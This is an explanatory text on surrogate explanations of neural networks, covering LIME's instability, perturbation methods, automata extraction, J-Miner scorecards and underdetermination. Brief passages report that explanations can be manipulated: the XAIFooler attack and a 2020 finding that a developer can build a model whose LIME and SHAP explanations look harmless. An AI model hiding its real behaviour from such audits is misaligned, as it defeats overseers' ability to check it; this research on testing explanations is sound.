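Three gastroenterologists also judged the direction of the coefficients on clinical cases. Agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.46 for Mistral Large to 0.70 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.635 among the physicians. By the definitions used for other explanations, this agreement measures plausibility, and a model could score well by listing the factors found in a textbook.

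## Why can a local surrogate misreport the prediction it explains?

A local surrogate summarises how the network responds to a set of altered texts, so the explanation depends on which texts are used and how they are weighted. The same network and review can produce different explanations under different settings, or in two runs with identical settings. The network's responses to the altered texts can also be a poor guide to how it handled the original, mostly because a sentence with random words missing is unlike anything in its training data.

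### The bandwidth

The bandwidth sets how quickly a perturbation loses weight as more words are removed. It can determine the sign of a coefficient, as it did for the word "came". Mardaoui and Garreau write that the default bandwidth "does not seem satisfactory in many respects".

In the "not bad" example, the coefficient of "bad" falls gradually as the bandwidth increases and the empty text gains influence, from +0.30 at the default bandwidth of 0.25 to +0.16 at 0.5 and just below zero at 1.

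Trying several bandwidths requires no extra runs of the network, because the bandwidth affects only the weights in the regression. If a word's coefficient keeps the same sign at every bandwidth tried, then at least the sign does not depend on which of them was chosen. If the sign changes, the word probably interacts with others, and no single coefficient will describe its effect well.

### Random sampling

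Two LIME runs on the same text can give different explanations because they use different random perturbations. Mardaoui and Garreau's bound on the number of perturbations needed is far too large to guide practice, so evidence on how much runs differ has to come from experiments.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on three language networks (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and three collections of texts. They explained the same texts with between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbations and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two of the collections and 71.5% on film reviews from IMDB. Longer texts gave less stable explanations. On the film reviews, small changes in the number of perturbations made a large difference when there were fewer than about 4,000.

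A run with 1,000 perturbations differs from the default in both sample size and random draw, so these figures don't establish how much two default runs would differ. They do suggest that studies with very few perturbations exaggerate the problem, a criticism Burger and colleagues make of an earlier study that used 500.

An attack called XAIFooler replaces less important words with similar ones to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the network's label the same. In one description of a patient's symptoms, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh, while the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers. Such a shift is not necessarily an error, because the network may rely less on "joint" in the new sentence.

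#### GLIME and other stabilised versions

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced the instability of LIME's image version to the tiny weights it gives most of its samples. These samples are copies of the image with patches covered at random, each with a probability of one half. With 20 patches, only about 2 copies in 100,000 have at most one patch covered. At the default bandwidth, a copy with one covered patch gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy with two gets about $10^{-14}$. Nearly all copies therefore have so little weight that the ridge penalty outweighs them and pushes the coefficients close to zero. The order of the coefficients then depends largely on chance.

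Tan and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Even with more than 2,000 copies, LIME's lists of the 20 most important patches from two runs had an index of about 0.4, which means they shared 11 or 12 patches.

The proposed remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling by drawing heavily altered copies rarely and giving every copy a weight of 1. Its coefficients converge to the same values as LIME's as the number of copies grows, but they get close with far fewer copies. At the default bandwidth, its Jaccard index was 0.952 with 128 copies.

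That number is less impressive than it looks, because high agreement between runs can simply mean that the samples hardly vary. Tan and colleagues' formula gives GLIME-Binomial a probability of $1/(1+e^{16})$, or about one in nine million, of covering each patch at this bandwidth. For an image with 20 patches, all 128 copies would almost certainly be identical to the original, and a regression on identical copies cannot show which patch matters. At a bandwidth of 5, where the copies do differ, the index with 128 copies was 0.493.

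The tiny-weights diagnosis also doesn't apply to LIME's default settings for text. The text version first picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, and its weights fall more slowly. In a long text the average weight is about 0.5, so 5,000 perturbations easily outweigh the penalty. Tan and colleagues did find GLIME-Binomial more stable than LIME when they tested DistilBERT on 100 IMDb reviews, across the bandwidths and sample sizes they tried. The gain was largest at small bandwidths, where weights are smallest.

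Other remedies keep LIME's sampling. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many perturbations each explanation needs, which makes the results more stable but can take much longer. It also points out that the lasso, which LIME can use to select a few words, makes irrelevant words more likely to be included. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that LIME spends most of its time running the network. The obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer perturbations, but then repeated runs disagree more. BayLIME measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all runs rank the words identically and 0 when there is no agreement. Because W depends only on ranks, BayLIME adds a second measure for the size of the scores.

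None of this makes a stable explanation correct. The coefficients for "not bad" are the same every time and still misleading.

### Altered inputs that never change the label

If the network is very confident, most small changes to the input barely affect its output, so the surrogate has little to learn from. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ABLE* that a surrogate should learn from inputs close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another.

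ABLE, which works on tables of numbers, adds a little random noise to the input to make 150 neighbours. It searches for the smallest change to each neighbour that flips the label, and then for the smallest change that flips it back. The two resulting points lie close to the decision boundary, on opposite sides. A logistic regression fitted to all the pairs approximates the boundary.

On six data sets with three networks each, the best version of ABLE had an average R-squared of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. However, Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own kind of neighbourhood, so the two numbers measure fit to different inputs. ABLE might not have the same lead if both surrogates had to fit the same inputs.

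They leave text to future work. A word can't change by 1% as an income can, so text would need substitutes for both the noise and the search. The meaning of the explanation would also change, because a surrogate fitted at the boundary shows which words would flip the label, and these may not be the words that made the network confident.

### Unnatural inputs

The usual objection to deleting words is that the network may only be reacting to strange text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this argument too weak. They reply that, for a single trained network, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. A network trained on such texts might have responded differently, but it would have been a different network.

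Hase and colleagues argue that readers assume a word's score reflects what the network learned from its training data. But on texts unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers the network started with and the order of the training examples. An explanation based on these outputs therefore partly reflects accidents of training. Hase and colleagues call it "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

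Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The explanation method removes a word by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder that never occurs in the training examples. The word's importance is the network's output for the word minus its output for the placeholder. The output for the placeholder might be 0.2 after one training run and 0.9 after another. A word with an output of 0.95 after both runs would then have an importance of 0.75 in the first network and 0.05 in the second, although both networks treat the word itself the same way.

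How much deleting tokens lowers accuracy also depends on how they are removed. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two tasks, classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy should reflect how much the altered inputs differed from the network's training data.

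Inserting the mask token and blocking the network's attention to the removed positions did the least damage. Deleting the tokens, as LIME usually does, was up to 4.72 points worse than the better of these two methods with RoBERTa on the sentiment task. Filling the gaps with words from a language model and averaging over the possibilities was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. More natural text may not solve the problem, because a fluent replacement can itself be evidence for another label.

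Blocking attention requires access to the network's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have. Hase and colleagues' main solution, training the network on texts with missing words, requires even more control and produces a different network. Slack and colleagues also showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### Generating fluent neighbours

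Other researchers leave the network unchanged and try to make the altered texts more natural. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn a text into a list of numbers and back. Its method, XPROA, finds real texts that are similar to the original but get the opposite label. It mixes the lists of numbers for these texts with the original's in small steps, then turns the results back into sentences that approach the original from the other side of the decision boundary. ABLE does something similar for tables.

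Generated sentences contain words that are not in the original text, and the surrogate scores these too. For "i love this story", XPROA's explanation included "hate" as a word that would push the prediction towards negative. Deleting words could not have shown this, and it allows only 16 masks for a four-word text.

The drawback is that one opaque network now shapes the explanation of another. For "the dessert is very bland", XPROA listed "sausage" and "rooms" among the important new words. Cai and colleagues point to a generated sentence containing "sausage" that the classifier wrongly labelled negative, so the score may reflect a real quirk of the classifier. But whether the surrogate detects such a quirk depends on which sentences the autoencoder generates. In their tests, explanation quality depended heavily on the choice of generator.

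They therefore offer a second method, XPROB, which edits real texts one word at a time and uses counts of neighbouring words to decide where each word fits. Anyone can follow the steps, but some of the results are ungrammatical. Cai and colleagues tested both methods on restaurant reviews and product review titles, which averaged fewer than nine words. Even for such short texts, the autoencoder needed 200,000 training texts, ten times as many as the classifier.

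*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the neighbours instead, and also returns the set of edits that would most influence the classifier's decision. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a free paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once. A regression can't separate the effects of changes that always occur together. If "dull" and "slow" disappear from exactly the same neighbours, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, so 0.4 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 0.4.

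### LIME-LLM: one mask, one text

Mihaila and colleagues reverse the order by drawing a mask first and then having a language model write exactly one text for it. The model must copy every word the mask keeps and may write new words only in the gaps. Each mask occurs once, so the regression has a record of which original words are present in each text.

The language model fills the gaps with neutral infills, which should preserve the network's original label, and boundary infills, which should change it. If "dull" is masked in "a dull film with a good cast", a neutral infill might be "slow" and a boundary infill "gripping". Language models tend to produce synonyms even when the infill should change the label, so the instructions for boundary infills forbid synonyms of important words. Each text's weight in the regression depends on its similarity to the original in both wording and meaning.

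The experiment used BERT classifiers and 150 texts, 50 from each of three data sets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, HateXplain contains toxic posts, and CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Mihaila and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and only unacceptable sentences from CoLA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 infilled versions of each text, 10 neutral and 10 boundary.

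They used ROC-AUC to compare the word scores with the words that people marked as important. ROC-AUC is the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gives 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
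| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated gradients, a white-box method, adds up the network's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real text. LIME-LLM outscored integrated gradients on all three data sets without access to the network's internals. On SST-2 its lead was only 0.016 on 50 texts, and it disappeared when GPT-4.1 wrote the infills and LIME-LLM scored 0.578. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases.

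These scores measure agreement with human choices, which is plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues call it fidelity. The paper does not report how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's, so the experiment can't show whether fluent neighbours improve fidelity.

#### Why plain LIME scores below chance

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to broken text. This is partly convincing for CoLA, because deleting a word from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves another ungrammatical sentence, so the classifier's output may hardly change. But uninformative perturbations should produce a random ranking and a score near 0.5. A score of 0.255 means LIME consistently ranked the marked words near the bottom. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598.

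A sign error would fit this pattern. Suppose the LIME scores measured support for one fixed class, such as "acceptable" on CoLA, instead of the class the network predicted. All 50 CoLA sentences are unacceptable, so every ranking would be reversed. SST-2 has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so correct and reversed rankings would roughly cancel out, giving a score near 0.5. This is only a guess, since Mihaila and colleagues don't state how they treated signs. They also give LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, although LIME's text code uses 25 on its own scale. The large gains over plain LIME are therefore weak evidence that fluent text helps.

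#### How much comes from the language model?

Part of LIME-LLM's agreement with people may come from the language model that writes the infills. To change the label, the method tends to mask words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. Those words are then missing from many of the texts where the label flips, so the regression gives them large coefficients, even if the new words helped to flip it. The scores could therefore look sensible mainly because of which words were masked.

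The human judgements may not be fully independent either. According to the paper's main text, two people marked the important words in the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences, but according to the appendix, people checked words that a language model had marked. If the appendix is right, Mihaila and colleagues scored a method that uses Claude against answers that an earlier Claude model helped to produce.

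Infilling also changes what a coefficient measures, from the effect of deleting a word to the effect of replacing it. Suppose a network gives "a dull film" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Deleting "dull" lowers this to 0.50, replacing it with "slow" lowers it to 0.85, and replacing it with "gripping" lowers it to 0.05. The effect of "dull" is then 0.40, 0.05 or 0.85. Replacement is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether different wording would have changed the decision. But the answer depends on the replacements, and in LIME-LLM on the mix of neutral and boundary infills, so a reader needs to see some of the generated texts along with the coefficients.

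### Networks that fill the gaps themselves

Large language models are also harder to test by masking words, because they can often guess what is missing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that masking tests are unreliable for these models, which may ignore the input and answer from knowledge acquired in training. For example, a model may continue to predict a sentiment after every word that expresses it has been masked.

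Suppose a review calls a famous film "wonderful". The model may have learned to associate the film's title with positive reviews. Deleting "wonderful" would then hardly change the output, and LIME would give the word a coefficient near zero. That coefficient correctly reflects the small effect of the deletion, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the word when it was present.

Herrewijnen and colleagues discuss tests of the explanations that language models give for their own answers, but their other objections also matter for LIME because it perturbs the input too. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a prediction. Averaging several answers to each perturbation would reduce the variation between runs, but each repetition adds thousands of runs at LIME's default settings. Unnatural text may also make a model refuse to answer.

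More fluent text reduces that last risk but can introduce another. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models may respond to patterns in synthetic text, for example by preferring their own writing. If a model judges infilled reviews partly by their style, a surrogate will attribute the effect of that style to the words the infills replaced.

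## How can a simple model stand in for the whole network?

Someone who wants to know how a network handles film reviews in general would have to read many local explanations and guess at the pattern. A global surrogate replaces them with one readable model. On some tasks, a very small surrogate reproduces most of the network's decisions, but how much a reader learns from it depends heavily on the surrogate's inputs.

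### The general recipe

Building any surrogate starts with a set of inputs and the network's answers to them. Here the inputs are texts of the kind that the network will have to handle. Each text must then be described by features that a person can understand, such as which words it contains. In the code of *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, fitting a tree to the network's answers differs from ordinary training in little more than the labels. The fitted surrogate must also agree with the network on new texts, because a large enough tree can memorise the network's answer to every text used in the fitting.

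The result depends largely on the choice of features and the type of simple model. The features can be words, named concepts or the network's own internal activations. The model can be a linear formula, a rule, a tree, an equation or an automaton (a small machine that reads a text symbol by symbol). Researchers have used a linear model to stand in for a network that assigns medical codes, and have also used prototype networks to stand in for language models.

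The third choice is the collection of texts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away regimes, groups of inputs that the network treats differently. Suppose the word "unpredictable" raises a network's probability of "positive" by 0.3 in film reviews and lowers it by 0.3 in car reviews, and is equally common in both. A linear surrogate fitted to 80% film reviews and 20% car reviews gives the word a coefficient of about +0.18, which is wrong for both kinds. With equal numbers of each, the coefficient is zero, so the word seems not to matter.

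Choosing the features is also computationally hard, because $p$ candidate features have $2^p$ possible subsets (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*). Vidal and Ferry also describe the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. This applies to surrogates too, so a short rule that matches a network 90% of the time may be one of many such rules, each using different words.

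### Automata from recurrent networks

Some of the older work on global surrogates used finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states, moves from one to another with each symbol it reads, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. An automaton with just two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", can check whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and a person can verify such a machine completely.

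*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L*, a 1987 algorithm for learning automata, to recurrent networks. These networks process a text one symbol at a time and pass a list of numbers, the state vector, from each step to the next. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network on that string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. This answer has to be approximated because nobody can test a network on every possible string.

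Their approximation builds a second, rougher automaton from the network's state vectors. It groups similar vectors and treats each group as one state, starting with a single group. When the two automata classify a string differently, the network's classification shows which one is wrong. If it is the one from L*, the string is returned to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the grouping was too coarse and one group is split. The process ends when the two automata agree, but this doesn't prove that either matches the network.

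The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each network trained on one of seven small benchmark languages. On random languages with ten states and three letters, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, some of them 1,000 symbols long. An older method, which divides the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and did not finish.

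The counterexamples were at least as informative as the automata. One network trained to recognise balanced parentheses classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, yet the extraction found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Another recognised simple e-mail addresses with 100% accuracy on its training and test sets, but it also accepted "25.net". The method found no useful automaton for this second network, and its best attempt had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton.

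Transformers, the design behind current language models, carry no state vector from symbol to symbol. In its place, Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the activations just before the output layer. They trained tiny one-layer transformers, three for each language. On the six languages that the transformers could learn, extraction recovered the exact target machine in 17 of 18 runs. On the one they could not learn, the language of strings with an odd number of ones, the transformers failed on strings longer than those in training, and the extracted machines matched them only about half the time near the end of long test strings.

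These alphabets had between 2 and 38 symbols, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. Recent work avoids this problem in different ways. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) extracts automata that assign numbers to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them, with formal guarantees for a restricted kind of transformer. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from records of the steps that language-model agents take, rather than from individual tokens. These automata summarise an agent's behaviour and help predict its next step or a coming failure, but they don't describe anything inside the model.

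### J-Miner: a short rule over internal activations

Rules over words are easy to read but miss most of what a language model extracts from a sentence. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its features from inside the network, which requires white-box access, and names them using the network's vocabulary.

Their main target networks are six classifiers based on Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each does one task with two possible labels, such as spam or not spam. At every token of a text, each layer of the network holds a list of numbers, $h$. J-Miner converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

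$$r = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, h).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a change in layer $\ell$ would affect the last layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales the result, and $U$ is the table the network uses to turn its last layer into words. This technique, the Jacobian lens, shows roughly which words an internal state would make the network more likely to produce.

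J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words at each token in each of the last ten layers. A word counts as active for a text if it is among the top three at any token in any of these layers. J-Miner excludes label words such as "spam" and "positive", because a rule that used them would explain nothing. It also excludes words that are active in fewer than 3% of texts.

J-Miner ranks the remaining words by how much more often they are active in one class than in the other. Suppose "worse" is active in 50% of the texts that the classifier labels negative and in 10% of those it labels positive, a gap of 40 percentage points. A rule that labels a text negative whenever "worse" is active, and positive otherwise, would match the classifier on 50% of its negatives and 90% of its positives, an average of 70%. J-Miner takes the 16 words with the largest gaps as yes-or-no variables. This is a shortcut,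 because Gao and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Two kinds of surrogate use these variables. A scorecard adds up weights:

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and a total above zero means the positive class. A Boolean rule combines at most five conditions with AND, OR and NOT. Both learn from the classifier's decisions, and Gao and colleagues measured their agreement with it on 3,300 unseen texts. For comparison, they fitted scorecards to the 16 most telling words that literally occur in the texts.

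| Task | One variable | Scorecard, 16 variables | Boolean rule | Scorecard, 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 76.0% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 66.3% |
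| Average | 76.7% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 71.7% |

A single variable is informative on most tasks, though barely on sarcasm, since always giving the classifier's most common answer would score 50% to 57%. Results were similar for classifiers built on other models, including Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. Across four of the tasks and six models, the 16-variable scorecards matched 77.3% to 95.3% of the classifiers' decisions.

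J-Miner's variables outperform literal words by a large margin, but the comparison is uneven. Many texts contain none of the 16 chosen words, so the literal rule can only give its default answer for them. J-Miner's variables come from a network that has already done much of the processing needed for the decision. A scorecard over these variables shows how cues combine into a decision, but not how the network derived the cues from the text.

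A more serious problem would be if the variables already contained the finished answer. Gao and colleagues checked this by using only layer 14, the earliest of the ten layers. On tweets, film reviews and toxicity, the scorecards' fidelity stayed within 1.8 points of its usual level. The label read directly from that layer, at the position where the network gives its answer, matched the final decision only 55% to 60% of the time. The cues were therefore available before the label was, at least at that position.

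The choice of lens hardly affects fidelity. On four tasks, fidelity averaged 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with a simpler lens without the matrix, and 91.7% with features from a separately trained sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The Jacobian lens does improve readability. Of the 64 variables it supplied, 63 were complete English words, compared with 24 for the simpler lens, which also produced fragments such as "erci" and "pekt".

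#### Agreement on the classifier's mistakes

A surrogate can agree with a network on most texts just because both are usually right. For example, a model that always gives the true label agrees with a 90% accurate classifier on 90% of texts, although it contains no information about the classifier. The two never agree on the texts the classifier gets wrong, so agreement on the classifier's mistakes is a stricter test of a surrogate.

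The six classifiers made 281 mistakes on the unseen texts. J-Miner's scorecards reproduced 66.2% of them, while the literal-word scorecards reproduced 50.9%, about the same as random guessing between two labels. So J-Miner captures something specific to the classifiers. But its scorecards still missed a third of the mistakes, compared with about 10% of the correct decisions, and mistakes are often the decisions that someone wants explained.

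In a control experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but refitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's answers. This made almost no difference: the refitted scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the classifier's mistakes, only seven fewer mistakes than before, and their average fidelity was 88.7%. The advantage therefore comes mostly from the information in the variables, probably because a classifier that misclassifies a text has misleading activations too.

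#### What a variable called "worse" means

On average, only 9.8% of activations occurred in texts that contained the variable's name. When Gao and colleagues ignored those activations and refitted the scorecards, fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.6%. With only those activations, fidelity fell to 63.3%.

For example, "worse" and "amazing" were both active in the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens produced "amazing" at the token "soooo", presumably because stretched-out words often come with enthusiasm. "Amazing" added to the positive side of the scorecard, but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it.

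A variable called "worse" records that "worse" was among the top three words somewhere in ten layers. It may reflect a general sense of disapproval, a comparison, or something with no good English name. "NOT worse" means only that the word wasn't in the top three in any of those layers, which is different from "better". Some of the information is at punctuation marks. When J-Miner ignored all tokens without letters or digits, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 84.7% on toxicity and from 84.3% to 80.5% on tweets. Readers who take the variable names literally will think the rule is easier to understand than it is.

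#### Deleting the words behind a variable

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the variables identify words that affect the classifier's score. For each text, they took the active variable with the largest contribution and deleted the words where the lens had read it. The sign of the variable's weight predicts whether the deletion will raise or lower the score. As a control, they deleted the same number of random words.

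In one toxic comment, the lens gave "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and its label to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" did not change the label.

Most cases were less clear. Averaged over the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time after targeted deletions and 48% after random ones. The prediction was right more often after targeted deletions on every task, by between 6.7 percentage points (sarcasm) and 21.5 (toxicity). For film reviews, it was right only 51% of the time, against 39% for random deletions. The test also left out more than a third of the texts, including those where the deletion would have removed at least half the words. Deleting words can change several variables at once and leaves unnatural text, so a wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the variable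 was irrelevant.

#### Running the rule without the classifier

The scorecard needs the classifier's activations, so it can't replace the classifier on its own. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the scorecard fixed and trained a text reader, a separate network with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text.

Surprisingly, fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the reader was often wrong about the variables. It got all 16 right for only 18.4% of texts. A second reader, which also learned from the classifier's verdicts during training, reached 93.3%. Its predictions of the variables were worse, with an average F1 score of 0.655 instead of 0.686. (F1 combines how many of the active variables the reader finds with how many of its finds are correct.)

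The tweet about *Twilight* shows how this can happen. The first reader dropped "amazing" and switched on seven more negative variables, which moved the score from −2.3 to −8.8. The verdict was right, but the reasons listed were no longer the classifier's. When the second reader changed a score, it moved the score towards the classifier's verdict 91% of the time. It seems to have learned the verdict and set the variables to match.

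The effect was strongest on sarcasm, where fidelity rose from 75.0% to 89.3% while F1 was only 0.363. An ordinary small network trained to copy the classifiers without a rule averaged 92.8% fidelity. We can therefore learn little about the rule from the second reader's 93.3%, and the scorecard that uses the classifier's own activations is the better explanation despite its lower fidelity.

### Surrogates of what models believe about patients

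Good features are much easier to find when the researcher writes the texts. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated 20,000 patients by drawing random values for 20 known risk factors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They described each patient in a short text and asked three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the patient's risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Each model answered ten times per patient. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to predict the answers from the risk factors.

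Most coefficients had the same sign for all three models, but some differed greatly. The coefficient for waist-hip ratio, an established risk factor, was 9.3 times as large for Claude as for GPT-4 and was not clearly different from zero for Gemini. Higher uric acid raised the predicted risk for GPT-4 and Claude but, contrary to the medical evidence, lowered it for Gemini.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues tested for racial bias in the models' estimates of how well the kidneys filter blood. A standard equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since abandoned. The researchers fitted an equation of the same form to the models' answers, so the factors can be compared directly. The factor was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.008 for Gemini and 1.227 for Claude, whose adjustment was larger than the 2009 equation's. Race varied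 at random among the simulated patients, so differences in their other characteristics are unlikely to explain these results.

The evidence that the surrogates match the language models is weaker. Han and colleagues tested the cardiovascular surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The surrogates ranked people's risk slightly better than two standard calculators, but this test measures accuracy on real outcomes, not agreement with the language models. In the kidney experiment, the average estimates of GPT-4 and its surrogate were close, at 111.7 and 111.0. But the language models' answers clustered around particular values while the surrogates' answers spread out smoothly, so individual answers could differ more than the averages suggest.

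### Rules written in English

A surrogate can also be a text. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model reacts to small changes in a prompt. Each change adds, removes or replaces one concept, such as replacing a sheep with a goat. An automatic judge decides whether the output now has a chosen property, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem. A language model then summarises the results as a "constitution", a list of successful and unsuccessful strategies.

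A language model tests a constitution by reading it and predicting whether a new edit will succeed. Wrong predictions serve as feedback for the next draft. On maths problems, revision raised prediction accuracy from 69% to 76% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 69% for o4-mini. For three image generators, accuracy rose from about 80% to 91–92%. When the task was to make models answer in fewer than 50 words, the first drafts already reached 87–97%, and revision added little.

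The constitutions contain usable information. Guidance from the constitution raised the share of maths problems that o4-mini got wrong from 10% to 87%, with at most four edits. The constitutions also suggest differences between models. Irrelevant extra variables confused GPT-5 but had little effect on o4-mini or the Gemini 2.5 models.

However, a language model has to interpret the list, and its own knowledge of what makes maths problems hard may account for part of the accuracy. So the list alone doesn't determine the predictions the way a scorecard's weights do. Kalibhat and colleagues add that a constitution may describe weaknesses of the automatic judge as well as the model being explained.

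### Equations with unreadable inputs

Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, used an exact formula instead. They ran each text through ModernBERT, a language network that represents the text as 768 numbers. They then used genetic programming to search for formulas that turn these numbers into class scores. This method starts with random formulas, then recombines and alters the better ones over many generations. The formulas use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

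On sentences from film reviews, the equations reached an average F1 score of 0.95. The version the researchers selected used only 31 of the 768 numbers. But they fitted the equations to the true labels rather than to a finished classifier's answers, so the score measures how well the equations do the task. The equations are not surrogates in the narrower sense, because there is no target network whose decisions they could reproduce.

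They are also hard to read. The two equations for film reviews had a median of 70 numbers and operations, nested 27 levels deep. In the researchers' analysis, the most influential inputs were dimension 687, which raised the predicted probability, and dimension 112, which lowered it. Neither dimension has a name, and the same two were the most influential in sorting newsgroup messages by topic. Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that tracing such a dimension back to words would require another attribution method.

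## Does a surrogate that gives the same answers give the true reasons?

A surrogate can match a network on every test text and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a company uses a network to flag emails for a manager and tests a surrogate on 1,000 of them. Of these emails, 300 contain both "refund" and "complaint", and 700 contain neither. The network flags emails based only on whether they contain "refund", while the surrogate uses only "complaint". They agree on all 1,000 emails, but the surrogate gives the wrong reason for all 300 flags.

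Two other rules would have done just as well in the test:

| Rule | Both words (300 emails) | Neither word (700) | Only "refund" (0) | Only "complaint" (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network: "refund" | flag | no flag | flag | no flag |
| Surrogate: "complaint" | flag | no flag | no flag | flag |
| Alternative: both words | flag | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| Alternative: either word | flag | no flag | flag | flag |

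This problem is called underdetermination. Several explanations fit the observations, which give no reason to prefer the right one. A million more emails of the same kind would not help. Preferring simple rules would not help either, because "refund" and "complaint" are equally simple.

Emails containing just one of the words would reveal the difference, because the network and the surrogate disagree on all of them. The measured fidelity therefore depends on how many such emails the test contains. If they make up 2% of next year's emails, the measured fidelity will be a high 98%, even though the surrogate's reason is still wrong.

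The company could also make such emails by deleting one of the words, as LIME does. In this example, that would immediately show that the surrogate gives the wrong reason. But a real network might also react to the odd wording, so natural emails would be better evidence.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a second model should not be used to justify decisions such as bail and parole. If the second model computed exactly what the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong. A model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it in any particular one.

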